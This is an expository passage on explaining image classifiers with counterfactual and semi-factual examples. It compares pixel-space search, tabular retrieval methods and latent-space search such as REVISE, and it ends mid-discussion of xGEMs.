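# Explaining image classifiers with counterfactual and semi-factual examples in feature space

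## Counterfactuals, semi-factuals and the spaces where they can be found

Counterfactual and semi-factual examples help explain a single decision of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Both start from the query, the input whose classification someone wants to understand. A counterfactual is a changed version of the query, or another example, that the classifier puts in a different class, while a semi-factual is one that it puts in the same class as the query. In everyday English, counterfactuals tend to begin with "if only" and semi-factuals with "even if".

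Philosophers debated both forms for decades before computer scientists took them up. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain an automated decision to the person it affects without describing how the system works internally. In their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have been p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. Semi-factuals have received less attention. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, searched the literature of AI, philosophy and psychology and found 62 core papers, while a survey of counterfactual explanation alone had counted 350.

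*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) uses a loan application to illustrate both semi-factuals and counterfactuals. Mark, who has a credit score of 550, asks a bank for $20,000 and gets it. A semi-factual is that the bank would still have lent him the money even if he had asked for $65,000. If he had asked for $70,000, the bank would have refused, which is a counterfactual. The decision boundary, the set of points at which the classifier is undecided between two classes, therefore lies between $65,000 and $70,000 for an applicant with Mark's score.

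Good counterfactuals and semi-factuals sit close to that boundary, on opposite sides of it. A counterfactual in which Mark asks for half a million would be true but useless, as would a semi-factual in which he asks for $20,100. Researchers therefore usually search for the counterfactual with the smallest change that alters the outcome, possibly spread over several features, and for the semi-factual with the largest change, usually to one key feature, that does not. People also draw different lessons from the two. From the $65,000 example, Mark can gather that the amount matters less than he thought and that something else, here his credit score, is keeping the decision the same. McCloy and Byrne measured this effect in an experiment that Aryal and Keane describe in their survey. Participants read about a man called Philip who eats an ice-cream sundae and has an allergic reaction. Those who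 learned that another dessert would have spared him rated his choice as more of a cause, while those who learned that a banana split would have caused the same reaction rated it as less of one.

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, brought semi-factuals to neural networks that classify images. One semi-factual opens the loop of a handwritten 9 until it looks much like a 4, yet the network still classifies it as a 9. A counterfactual starts from an 8 that the network had misclassified as a 3 and redraws the stroke until the network classifies it as an 8. Readers can see what changed in both, but automating such changes is difficult because an image, unlike a table, has no column for a feature such as the loop.

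### An image classifier in two parts

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of roughly 200,000 numbers. A typical neural classifier first condenses them into a much shorter vector and then decides on the basis of that vector alone. In the notation that Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use with small differences, an encoder $F$ turns the image $x$ into a vector of latent features $z$, and a linear layer followed by a function called softmax turns $z$ into probabilities:

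$$z = F(x), \qquad s = Wz + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each class, $b$ has one constant for each class, and $s$ holds the resulting scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, without changing their order.

$F$ is the only complicated part of the classifier, because the class scores are linear in $z$. The boundary between class $i$ and class $j$ is the set of vectors $z$ for which $(w_j - w_i)\cdot z + (b_j - b_i) = 0$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the corresponding rows of $W$. (With more than two classes, only the part where these two score highest counts.) This boundary is flat in feature space, but in pixel space it is curved and nobody can write down its shape. It is therefore easy to calculate how far $z$ lies from another class and in which direction, but hard to tell what an image with an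 altered $z$ would look like.

Making the picture requires a decoder, a function that turns a latent vector back into an image. In an autoencoder, an encoder learns to compress each image into a short vector while a decoder learns to rebuild the image from that vector. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also arranges its vectors smoothly, so that new vectors decode to sensible images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which turns random vectors into images, with a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and can then generate an image from pure noise. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes VAEs as prone to blur, GANs as unstable to train, and diffusion models as the current standard.

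These models differ in how much they compress images. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses a VAE with 64 latent dimensions for 784-pixel images of digits. StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, has a 512-dimensional latent space by default. A plain diffusion model does not compress images, because its latent vector is as large as the image, but latent diffusion models and diffusion autoencoders do.

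### Why the smallest change to the pixels explains nothing

One could skip the latent vector and look for the counterfactual among the pixels. The usual formulation, which goes back to Wachter and colleagues, is to find the $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + \lambda\,\ell(f(x'), y')$$

where $d$ measures the distance from the query, $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's answer $f(x')$ is from the wanted class $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a loan this works well. For an image, it is the recipe for an adversarial example, an image changed imperceptibly, or without meaning to a person, so that the classifier changes its answer.

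*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measured how small a change can alter a classifier's label. Its algorithm treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, a strong network at the time, the average change on ImageNet photographs, measured as a vector, was 0.19% of the length of the image vector. In the paper's illustration, the label of a whale changes to "turtle", but the image still looks exactly like a whale. Such small changes can suffice because an image contains so many numbers. If each of 200,000 numbers moves slightly in the direction that favours the new class, the effects on the score add up, while the change remains invisible to the eye. Turning the whale into an actual turtle takes a far larger change, so a search for the smallest change that alters the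 label does not produce an image of a turtle.

Wachter and colleagues saw the difficulty and called DeepFool's perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They gave two reasons why such images fail as explanations: the distance measures in use spread the change over many pixels instead of a few, and the results lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, rejected both reasons. Other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel is often enough to change a network's classification, yet such a change is still meaningless. Adversarial images also still fool networks after being printed and photographed, which makes it hard to call them impossible. Browne and Swift argued that the loan differs from the photograph in what its numbers mean. "If your income had been £45,000" is informative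 because people reason about income, whereas they do not reason about the redness of one pixel.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two differently. An adversarial example must be misclassified but need not be the closest one available, whereas a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input and may be classified correctly. His example is a loan applicant who gets her money by declaring two pets she does not own. Every feature in this example is readable, yet it is still an attack, so readable features do not rule out adversarial examples. For images, though, Browne and Swift's point matters more, because a difference that viewers cannot see does not explain the classification to them.

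The invisible change in an adversarial image can still accurately reflect what the classifier has learned, even if people cannot interpret it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the class very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds a group missing from this account, "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of network weights.

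Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, makes it harder to change a classifier's answer with invisible changes to an image. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), an adversarially trained network called Swin-L classifies 79.7% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, and 62.3% when a standard attack may shift each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The attack therefore still changes the answer for about a fifth of the pictures the network gets right. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models score 8.5 to 20 percentage points below ordinary models of the same architecture. Oueslati and colleagues acknowledge that robust classifiers yield more coherent counterfactuals, but anyone who wants to understand an ordinary classifier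 already in use learns little from the counterfactuals of a different, more robust one.

### Two spaces called latent

The common remedy is to search over latent vectors instead of pixels, but papers use the term "latent space" for two different spaces. The classifier feature space contains the vectors $z$ that the explained classifier computes, usually in the layer before its output. The generative latent space contains the vectors $u$ of a separate generative model, which may have been trained without the classifier.

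```
THROUGH THE GENERATIVE LATENT SPACE
in:   query x
      x  -> [second network: encoder]    -> u
      u  -> edit                         -> u'
      u' -> [second network: generator]  -> image x'
      x' -> classifier (F, then W and b) -> class of x'
out:  image x' and its class

THROUGH THE CLASSIFIER FEATURE SPACE
in:   query x
      x  -> F                            -> z
      z  -> edit                         -> z'
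      z' -> W and b                      -> class of z'
      z' -> [second network: decoder]    -> image x'
      x' -> classifier (F, then W and b) -> class of x'
out:  vector z', image x', and a class for each
```

On the generative route, the edit is made in the generator's latent space, and the generator then draws the result. The classifier can steer the edit. In Goldwasser and Hooker's method, for example, its gradient passes back through the generator to $u$. Because every candidate is an image the generator can draw, most meaningless noise is kept out, but the generator's biases can affect the edit. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a classifier of blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing make-up. Methods that follow a single direction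 in latent space may change the hair and the person's apparent sex together, so the viewer cannot tell which change the classifier responded to.

The generator does not entirely rule out adversarial examples either. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, distinguish two ways in which a latent search can go wrong. It can leave the region of realistic images, or it can stay there but end on an image that the classifier puts in the new class and no person does. Reznik and colleagues found evidence that even robust classifiers disagree with people in this way. They searched the inputs of a GAN for images on which two robust networks gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, matched a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average,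 while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

The feature-space route uses the classifier's own feature space and decision boundary, and the second network is needed only after the edit, to turn the edited vector $z'$ into an image $x'$. Kenny and Keane take a GAN trained on the same data and search for an input that makes it generate an image with features as close as possible to $z'$. Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder on the classifier's own features. With either method, $z'$ may be a vector that no image produces, and the features of the finished image, $F(x')$, need not equal $z'$. The edited vector can therefore cross the boundary even if the image does not, which is why the diagram has two classes at the end of this route.

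Adversarial examples can also arise from that gap. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained their decoder with a simple penalty for differing from the query, it learned to return the query with imperceptible noise that made the classifier predict the target class. They had to replace the penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between feature vectors.

### Valid, plausible and faithful

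Examples can be judged on validity, plausibility and faithfulness, and an image can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. An example is valid if the real classifier assigns it the intended class, which is a different class from the query's for a counterfactual and the same class for a semi-factual. Validity is easy to achieve for a semi-factual because the unchanged query already qualifies, so the difficulty is in how far the image can be changed. An example is plausible if it looks like, or lies near, real data. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier has learned and how it decides.

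In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. The two coincide only to the extent that the classifier has learned the data well. Chowdhury and colleagues define faithfulness slightly differently, as agreement with both the classifier's features and its boundaries, and how to measure it is disputed.

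An example from Altmeyer and colleagues shows that a counterfactual can change a classifier's prediction without looking like the new class. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy, took a 9 that it classified correctly, and used three methods to turn it into a 7. The network gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7. The pixel search of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that reduces the classifier's uncertainty produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE, produced by far the most convincing 7.

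Altmeyer and colleagues leave open whether the REVISE image is faithful, but the other images partly answer this. The network can classify a picture as a 7 with high confidence while it is still plainly a 9, so the strokes that REVISE redrew are not necessary for that classification. Someone who saw only the REVISE image would conclude that the network had learned what a 7 looks like, when that knowledge came from the VAE. The image is therefore misleading as an explanation of this network, even though it is valid and plausible.

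### When the vector is the input

The classifiers discussed so far take images as input, with the latent vector as an intermediate step. A latent-feature classifier takes the latent vector itself as input. The most common kind is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen, pretrained encoder. For example, *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image encoder of the same name, evaluates the encoder partly by training a linear probe to classify ImageNet images from the summary vector the encoder outputs for each one.

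The formula is still $Wz + b$, but the classifier being explained now takes latent features as input instead of images. A counterfactual for an image classifier claims that a different picture would have had a different class, which is true only if the generated picture actually crosses the boundary. For a latent-feature classifier, the claim is about a different vector, so anyone can check it by multiplying, and it is as exact as the statement about Mark and his $70,000. A decoder is still useful for showing people what the edit looks like, but a bad decoder makes only the illustration wrong, not the claim. Bender and colleagues train their decoder directly on the frozen encoder's features, so that it draws what that encoder computes and not a substitute from another model's space.

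A latent-feature classifier therefore works as in Mark's example, taking a row of numbers as input and returning a decision. Mark's columns have names, but a feature vector has hundreds or thousands of unlabelled columns, and a reader can't interpret a change in one of them from 0.3 to 0.9 until someone finds out what that column responds to.

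## What the tabular methods compute, and why pixels defeat them

Methods that find counterfactuals and semi-factuals for tabular data can also run on latent vectors. Whether the results are useful depends on what each method computes and what it assumes about the columns.

### The counterfactual objective

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the objective that balances a loss against the distance from the query has this exact form:

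$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The loss is the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output $y'$. It stops the search from returning the query itself, while the distance term favours inputs close to the query. The algorithm solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The optimisation algorithms used to train networks can solve for $x'$ by adjusting the input and keeping the weights fixed. Because the search can get stuck in a local optimum, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points, keep the best result and suggest offering the others as alternative explanations.

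For the distance, they propose

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance of the cases in the data from that feature's median. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale, so a change counts as large if it is large compared with how much people usually differ in that feature. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change a few features and leave the rest as they were.

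The recommended changes can depend on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then looked for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, an unscaled squared distance gave a counterfactual with an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance. When each feature was scaled by its spread, the same network gave the same student a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

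For the Black students in this example, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome.

A simpler kind of counterfactual, the nearest unlike neighbour, needs no optimisation. It is the case closest to the query among those in the dataset that belong to a different class. It is plausible because it is a real case, but where data are sparse it may lie well beyond the decision boundary and differ from the query in every column.

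### Semi-factuals from existing cases

The first semi-factual methods also retrieved real cases. In *Testing Most Distant Neighbor (MDN) Variants for Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI*, Aryal and Keane give the example of a system that recommends releasing a patient, John, from hospital with a temperature of 100.5°F. His nearest neighbour in the records, Billy, was released with 100.1°F. Matt, who was released with 102°F, is a more convincing precedent, because if Matt was well enough to leave, so is John. Early systems relied on hand-coded values for how convincing each difference was, and Aryal and Keane's survey reports that one team had to redefine those values halfway through a user study.

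Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, removed most of that labour by using the nearest unlike neighbour as a landmark. KLEOR stands for "knowledge-light explanation-oriented retrieval". In its simplest variant, Sim-Miss, the semi-factual is the case $x$ in the query's class $G$ that is most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour $n$:

$$\arg\max_{x\in G}\;\mathrm{Sim}(x,n)$$

Such a case is likely to be near the boundary, but if the boundary bends, the case may be near a part of it that is far from the query. The Global-Sim variant therefore accepts only cases that are more similar to the query than $n$ is. Attr-Sim compares each feature separately and favours cases that are more similar to the query than $n$ on as many features as possible. In a user test described in the survey, people judged the semi-factuals from Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim as good as those from the hand-coded method.

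The Most Distant Neighbor method, which Aryal and Keane introduced in the same survey as a simple benchmark, does without the landmark. It takes each feature in turn as the key feature $f$ and divides the cases in the query's class into those with higher and those with lower values of $f$ than the query. Within each set $S$, it gives every case $x$ the score

$$\mathrm{sfs}(q,x)=\frac{\mathrm{same}(q,x)}{F}+\frac{\mathrm{diff}(q_f,x_f)}{\mathrm{diff}_{\max}(q_f,S_f)}$$

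Here $F$ is the total number of features and $\mathrm{same}$ counts the other features on which $x$ matches the query. Numerical values match if they differ by at most 20% of the feature's standard deviation. The second fraction is the difference on the key feature divided by the largest such difference in the set. The case with the highest score over all features becomes the semi-factual.

Suppose that Mark's application has four features (amount, credit score, age and duration) and that three other accepted applicants asked for more than his $20,000. Ann asked for $35,000 and matches Mark on everything else. Ben asked for $65,000 and matches him on credit score and age. Cat asked for $80,000 and matches him on nothing. The largest difference in amount is Cat's $60,000, so the scores with amount as the key feature are:

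- Ann: 3/4 + 15/60 = 1.00
- Ben: 2/4 + 45/60 = 1.25
- Cat: 0/4 + 60/60 = 1.00

The method selects Ben, but his loan also differs from Mark's in duration, so his case does not quite show that the amount alone could have been $65,000. The method's main weakness in its first test was poor sparsity, meaning too many changed features. On three of seven datasets, every semi-factual it found differed from the query in at least three features.

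Aryal and Keane later multiplied the score by $1/(F-\mathrm{same}(q,x))$ to penalise extra differences. Ann now scores 1.00, Ben 0.63 and Cat 0.25, so Ann becomes the semi-factual. She differs from the query in fewer features than the previous choice, but her amount is much less impressive. Their experiments showed the same trade-off. On a dataset of adults' incomes, the share of semi-factuals that differed from the query in a single feature rose from 3% to 14%, while the average distance from the query fell from 0.39 to 0.27.

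### Semi-factuals that offer a benefit or a reason

A large change is not always one that the person would want. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, therefore replaced distance with gain, the benefit that a person would get from the change. An applicant whose loan the bank has accepted gains from learning that half the down-payment would have been enough, and gains nothing from learning that twice the down-payment would also have been accepted. Their method, S-GEN, looks for $m$ actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ that maximise

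$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}P(x,a_i)\,G(x,a_i)+\gamma R \quad\text{subject to}\quad H(x,a_i)\ge 0$$

$G$ is the gain from an action and $P$ is the plausibility of the result. Multiplying them means an action scores well only if it is both beneficial and plausible. $R$, weighted by $\gamma$, is the average distance between the suggestions and discourages near-copies. The constraint on $H$ enforces robustness by requiring the outcome to stay positive for the changed application and for everything within a small distance of it. This matters because someone who triples a loan and then spends six months looking for a house may get a new credit card in the meantime.

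S-GEN can also use a causal model of the features, so that lowering income, for example, automatically raises the debt-to-income ratio. Someone has to supply that model and define what counts as a gain for each person. In the experiments, Kenny and Huang measured gain as distance, and S-GEN achieved larger gains than adapted versions of older methods.

They also asked 15 people to rate explanations for usefulness from 1 to 5. For accepted loans, semi-factuals averaged 3.60 and counterfactuals 2.33. For rejected loans, the order reversed, with semi-factuals at 2.6 and counterfactuals at 4.53. This makes sense, since a rejected applicant wants to know how to get the loan. A typical query to an image classifier involves no application to accept or reject, so the study gives little guidance on which kind of example would help there.

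The informative semi-factuals method, which Aryal and Keane published in 2026, adds a reason to the semi-factual. For a query $x_q$ and a key feature $k$, it searches for cases $x$ that do well on two objectives:

$$\text{maximise } |x^k-x_q^k| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{minimise } \sum_{i\ne k}|x^i-x_q^i|$$

A semi-factual $x$ should change the key feature as much as possible and everything else as little as possible. The classifier must give $x$ the same class as the query, and the logarithm of its estimated probability density must lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the dataset's average, so that $x$ is about as probable as ordinary data. A genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines and mutates its best candidates and returns a set of semi-factuals that balance the two objectives differently.

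To find the reason, the method creates ten intermediate cases along a straight line from the query to each semi-factual. At each one it uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, to calculate how much each feature contributes. As Mark's requested amount rises from $20,000 to $65,000, the amount contributes less to his acceptance and his credit score contributes more, even though the score stays at 550. Aryal and Keane call this pattern a seesaw. The method keeps the semi-factual in which the key feature's contribution falls most consistently, and gives the feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the reason. Mark would learn that he could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score is fair.

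The seesaw also appears in semi-factuals from methods that aren't designed to produce it. Aryal and Keane ran eight existing methods on seven datasets, picked the best semi-factual for each query, and found the pattern in 89% of a sample (9,175 of 10,300). That figure would be more informative alongside the rate for poor semi-factuals, because some of the datasets have 20 or more features, and with that many, one is likely to rise by chance while the key feature falls.

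They then tested the new method on 38,223 queries from five datasets, comparing its semi-factual for each query with the best one that any of the eight older methods found. Almost 100% of its semi-factuals showed the seesaw on four of the datasets, and the share was higher than for the older methods on all five. This mainly confirms that the method works as designed, since it selects for the seesaw. Its semi-factuals also changed fewer features and lay more securely in the query's class on all five datasets. On most datasets, they were further from the query and more plausible.

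Two user studies, with 15 participants each, tested whether people like the results. Every participant saw 32 loan decisions, half of them acceptances, and chose the more useful of two explanations for each:

| Choice | Loan accepted | Loan rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-factual with a reason, over the same one without | 69% | 80% |
| Semi-factual with a strong seesaw, over one with a weak seesaw (neither gave a reason) | 69% | 81% |

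In one of the scenarios, a rejected applicant learns that the bank would have refused her even $1,397 because she is 57. The reason is the more important half of that explanation, since it gives her something to contest. But participants in the first study only chose between a reason and no reason, so the results don't show whether they preferred the true reason or would have preferred any reason to none. In the second study, the stronger semi-factuals also changed the key feature more, and people may have responded only to that. Neither study measured whether the explanations helped anyone predict the bank's decisions.

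### Do semi-factuals need counterfactuals as guides?

KLEOR needs a counterfactual before it can find a semi-factual, while the Most Distant Neighbor method and S-GEN do not. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, tested whether such guidance helps by comparing four methods of each kind on seven tabular datasets. They used five metrics:

- distance from the query
- plausibility, measured as the distance to the nearest training case
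- confusability, the risk of mistaking the semi-factual for a member of the other class
- robustness, whether a slightly different query leads to a similar semi-factual
- sparsity, which is 1 divided by the number of changed features

They concluded that guidance does not decide the matter. The Most Distant Neighbor method, with its revised score, had the best average rank, followed by C2C-VAE, which uses a counterfactual, and by an older method called Local-Region, which does not. No method was good at everything. Most Distant Neighbor came first for confusability and second for plausibility, but only fourth for distance and sparsity and fifth for robustness. The scores on the dataset of adults' incomes, which Aryal and Keane scaled to run from 0 to 1, show how differently the methods behave:

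| Method | Guided by a counterfactual | Distance (higher is better) | Plausibility (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Distant Neighbor | no | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Local-Region | no | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| DSER | no | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| S-GEN | no | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| KLEOR (Attr-Sim) | yes | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| PIECE | yes | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
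| C2C-VAE | yes | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| DiCE | yes | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

DSER illustrates the danger of reading one column at a time. It had the best sparsity on six of the seven datasets and the shortest distance on all seven, so it typically changed one feature by almost nothing. A semi-factual like that is sparse and true, but as useless as telling Mark that he could have asked for $20,100. (DSER's designers made it to explain why a model declines to give a prediction, which is a different task.)

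Two of the methods, PIECE and C2C-VAE, come from image research, and Aryal and Keane had to adapt both to tabular data. PIECE normally compares a network's latent features with their usual values in another class, so they fitted its probability distributions to the table columns instead. They rebuilt C2C-VAE, which works in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, with layers suited to tables. The scores therefore measure these adaptations, not how well either method explains an image classifier. Aryal (2024), in *Semi-factual Explanations in AI*, noted that semi-factuals for images had received less attention and planned to extend the Most Distant Neighbor method to images.

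### How hard it is to find the best example

None of the search methods above guarantees the best possible counterfactual or semi-factual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that for some models no fast method can guarantee it. The paper surveys what is known about each type of model and adds three theorems about the objective of Wachter and colleagues. The theorems apply to three types of model when all inputs are yes-or-no features: neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models. The neural networks use the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

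If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can always find a near-optimal counterfactual for these models in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For a model of size $n$ and any polynomial $p$, such an algorithm cannot even guarantee a value of the objective within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the best one. Almost all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which says, roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The proofs encode a hard logic puzzle in the model, so a fast way to find counterfactuals within that factor would also solve the puzzle quickly.

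These are worst-case results, so a search may still do well on the models people train. They leave open how hard the problem is for continuous inputs, such as pixel intensities or latent features. They also do not cover approximating semi-factuals, although earlier work had shown that it is hard to find the exact largest change that leaves a ReLU network's answer the same. Artelt and colleagues list fast exact algorithms for finding counterfactuals for single decision trees and for perceptrons, which classify by a weighted sum of their inputs. A linear probe with two classes has the same form as a perceptron, so the search is easy and the difficulty lies in what the columns mean.

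### What goes wrong with pixels, and what latent features restore

All of these methods were designed for tables with named columns. The Most Distant Neighbor method might report that an image would still be a 9 even if the pixel in row 12, column 20 were white. Even if that is true, the pixel has no fixed meaning, because it shows a different part of the digit if the digit moves slightly to the left. Gain makes no sense for a pixel either, and nobody can use "because of the pixel in row 7" as a reason. The informative semi-factuals method would also be extremely slow, because it treats every feature in turn as the key feature and, with the published settings, examines about 5,000 candidates for each. Explaining one classification of a 256 by 256 pixel colour image would require almost a billion candidates.

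With a latent vector of 512 features, the number falls to about 2.6 million, and each feature is more likely to respond to something like a stroke or a texture wherever it appears in the image. But the features still have no names, and S-GEN would need information on whether increasing an unnamed feature is beneficial and which other features it affects.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how similar two images look. Suppose an image shows a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, because 20 turn black and 20 turn white. Erasing it changes only 20. If distance is the sum of the changes, the small shift is twice as large as the deletion. The nearest unlike neighbour of a digit may therefore be an image whose ink happens to overlap with the digit's, rather than the one that looks most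 similar. Scaling by the median absolute deviation does not help, because the deviation is zero for any pixel that is black in more than half of the images, and the formula then divides by zero.

In the classifier's feature space, the image with the moved stroke stays close to the original if the classifier has learned to ignore small shifts. Distance there reflects how differently the classifier represents two images, which is relevant to explaining it, but it does not measure how different they look. An adversarial image can look identical to the original and still have features far from the original's, and a small step in feature space does not guarantee a small visible change. The division by zero can also return, because many networks apply ReLU to their features, which may leave some features at zero for more than half of the images.

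The preference for few changes works for loans because each column is a separate fact. In an image, a change that people would describe in a few words, such as opening the loop of a 9, affects dozens of pixels at once. If it alters 40 pixels, its sparsity is 1/40, whereas turning one corner pixel grey gets a perfect score of 1. Changing a single latent feature is an improvement because it can alter all the pixels of a loop together. But it can also alter several visible things together, like the blond hair and apparent sex in the example from Bender and colleagues, so the viewer sees several changes when only one number has changed.

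Sparsity is a further problem for methods that retrieve real cases. As a rough calculation, suppose that a latent vector has 512 features that vary independently and follow a bell curve, and that two values match if they differ by at most 20% of a standard deviation. Two random vectors then match on about 11% of their features, and almost every pair matches on between 7% and 15%. The first part of the Most Distant Neighbor score would therefore be nearly the same for every candidate, and the semi-factual would be the image with the most extreme value on some feature, however little else it had in common with the query. The revised score has the same problem, because the number of unmatched features hardly varies. Real latent features are correlated, so some pairs of images will match on more features. Even so, a collection of photographs is very unlikely to contain two that differ in only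 one latent feature, whereas a table with ten columns may contain two applicants who differ only in the amount they asked for.

A method can avoid this by constructing an example instead of retrieving one, but then it has to tell plausible examples from implausible ones. The informative semi-factuals method estimates a probability density with a Gaussian copula, which models the distribution of each column and the correlation between each pair of columns. This is manageable for a table with 20 features, which has 190 pairs. The colour image has about 19 billion, and knowing them all perfectly would not be enough, because whether pixels form a whale depends on far more than the correlations between pairs. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that counterfactuals could not be reliable explanations for images until researchers had found better ways to characterise such data.

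A vector of 512 features has about 131,000 pairs of features, few enough to estimate from a large set of images. A density fitted to latent vectors can rule out combinations of features unlike any in the training data. But the density applies only to the vector, so the decoded image may still be blurry or fall into another class.

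## Searching the latent space of a generative model

A search through latent vectors can make sure that the final image has the intended class by decoding every candidate and running the classifier on the result. REVISE, which generated the convincing 7 in the example from Altmeyer and colleagues, works this way. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues designed it mainly to tell bank customers what they could change to get a better decision, but they also tried it on photographs of faces (*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making*, 2019).

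### From columns to latent vectors

REVISE keeps the two terms of the objective of Wachter and colleagues, one for the class and one for the distance, but it searches over a latent vector $u$ instead of the input itself:

$$\min_{u}\;\ell\big(f(G(u)),y'\big)+\lambda\,c\big(x,G(u)\big)$$

$G$ is the decoder of a VAE, $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ is the wanted class, and $c$ is a distance between the query $x$ and the decoded candidate. The weight $\lambda$ now belongs to the distance. The search has four steps:

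1. The VAE's encoder $E$ turns the query into a starting vector, $u_0=E(x)$.
2. The decoder draws $G(u)$, and the classifier scores the drawing.
3. The gradient of the objective passes back through the classifier and the decoder to $u$, and $u$ moves a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the class changes. The last drawing is the counterfactual.

Because of step 3, this search produces less noise than a search over pixels. The classification part of the gradient at $u$ is $J_G(u)^{\top}\nabla\ell$, where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and the matrix $J_G(u)$ records how each pixel changes with each entry of $u$. An adversarial attack uses $\nabla\ell$ directly. Multiplying by $J_G(u)^{\top}$ removes the parts of $\nabla\ell$ that the decoder cannot produce with a small change in $u$, including most patterns of faint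 noise.

The decoder can still produce an impossible result, as one of Joshi and colleagues' credit examples shows. A client's highest bill in the past six months was 2,240, and the most recent was 2,050. For a neural network that predicted default, REVISE proposed a highest bill of about 1,549 and a most recent bill of about 2,060. As Joshi and colleagues point out, this is contradictory, because the highest bill cannot be lower than the most recent one. An impossible shadow or ear in a photograph may be harder to notice than a mistake like this in a table.

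Joshi and colleagues had already applied the same kind of objective to faces a year earlier. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond. One learned from all the photographs of black-haired and blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other learned only from black-haired men and blond women, so it could use a person's sex as a cue for hair colour. The search then changed the hair colour in each photograph, using the same VAE for both classifiers, and a third network judged whether the person's apparent sex had changed as well:

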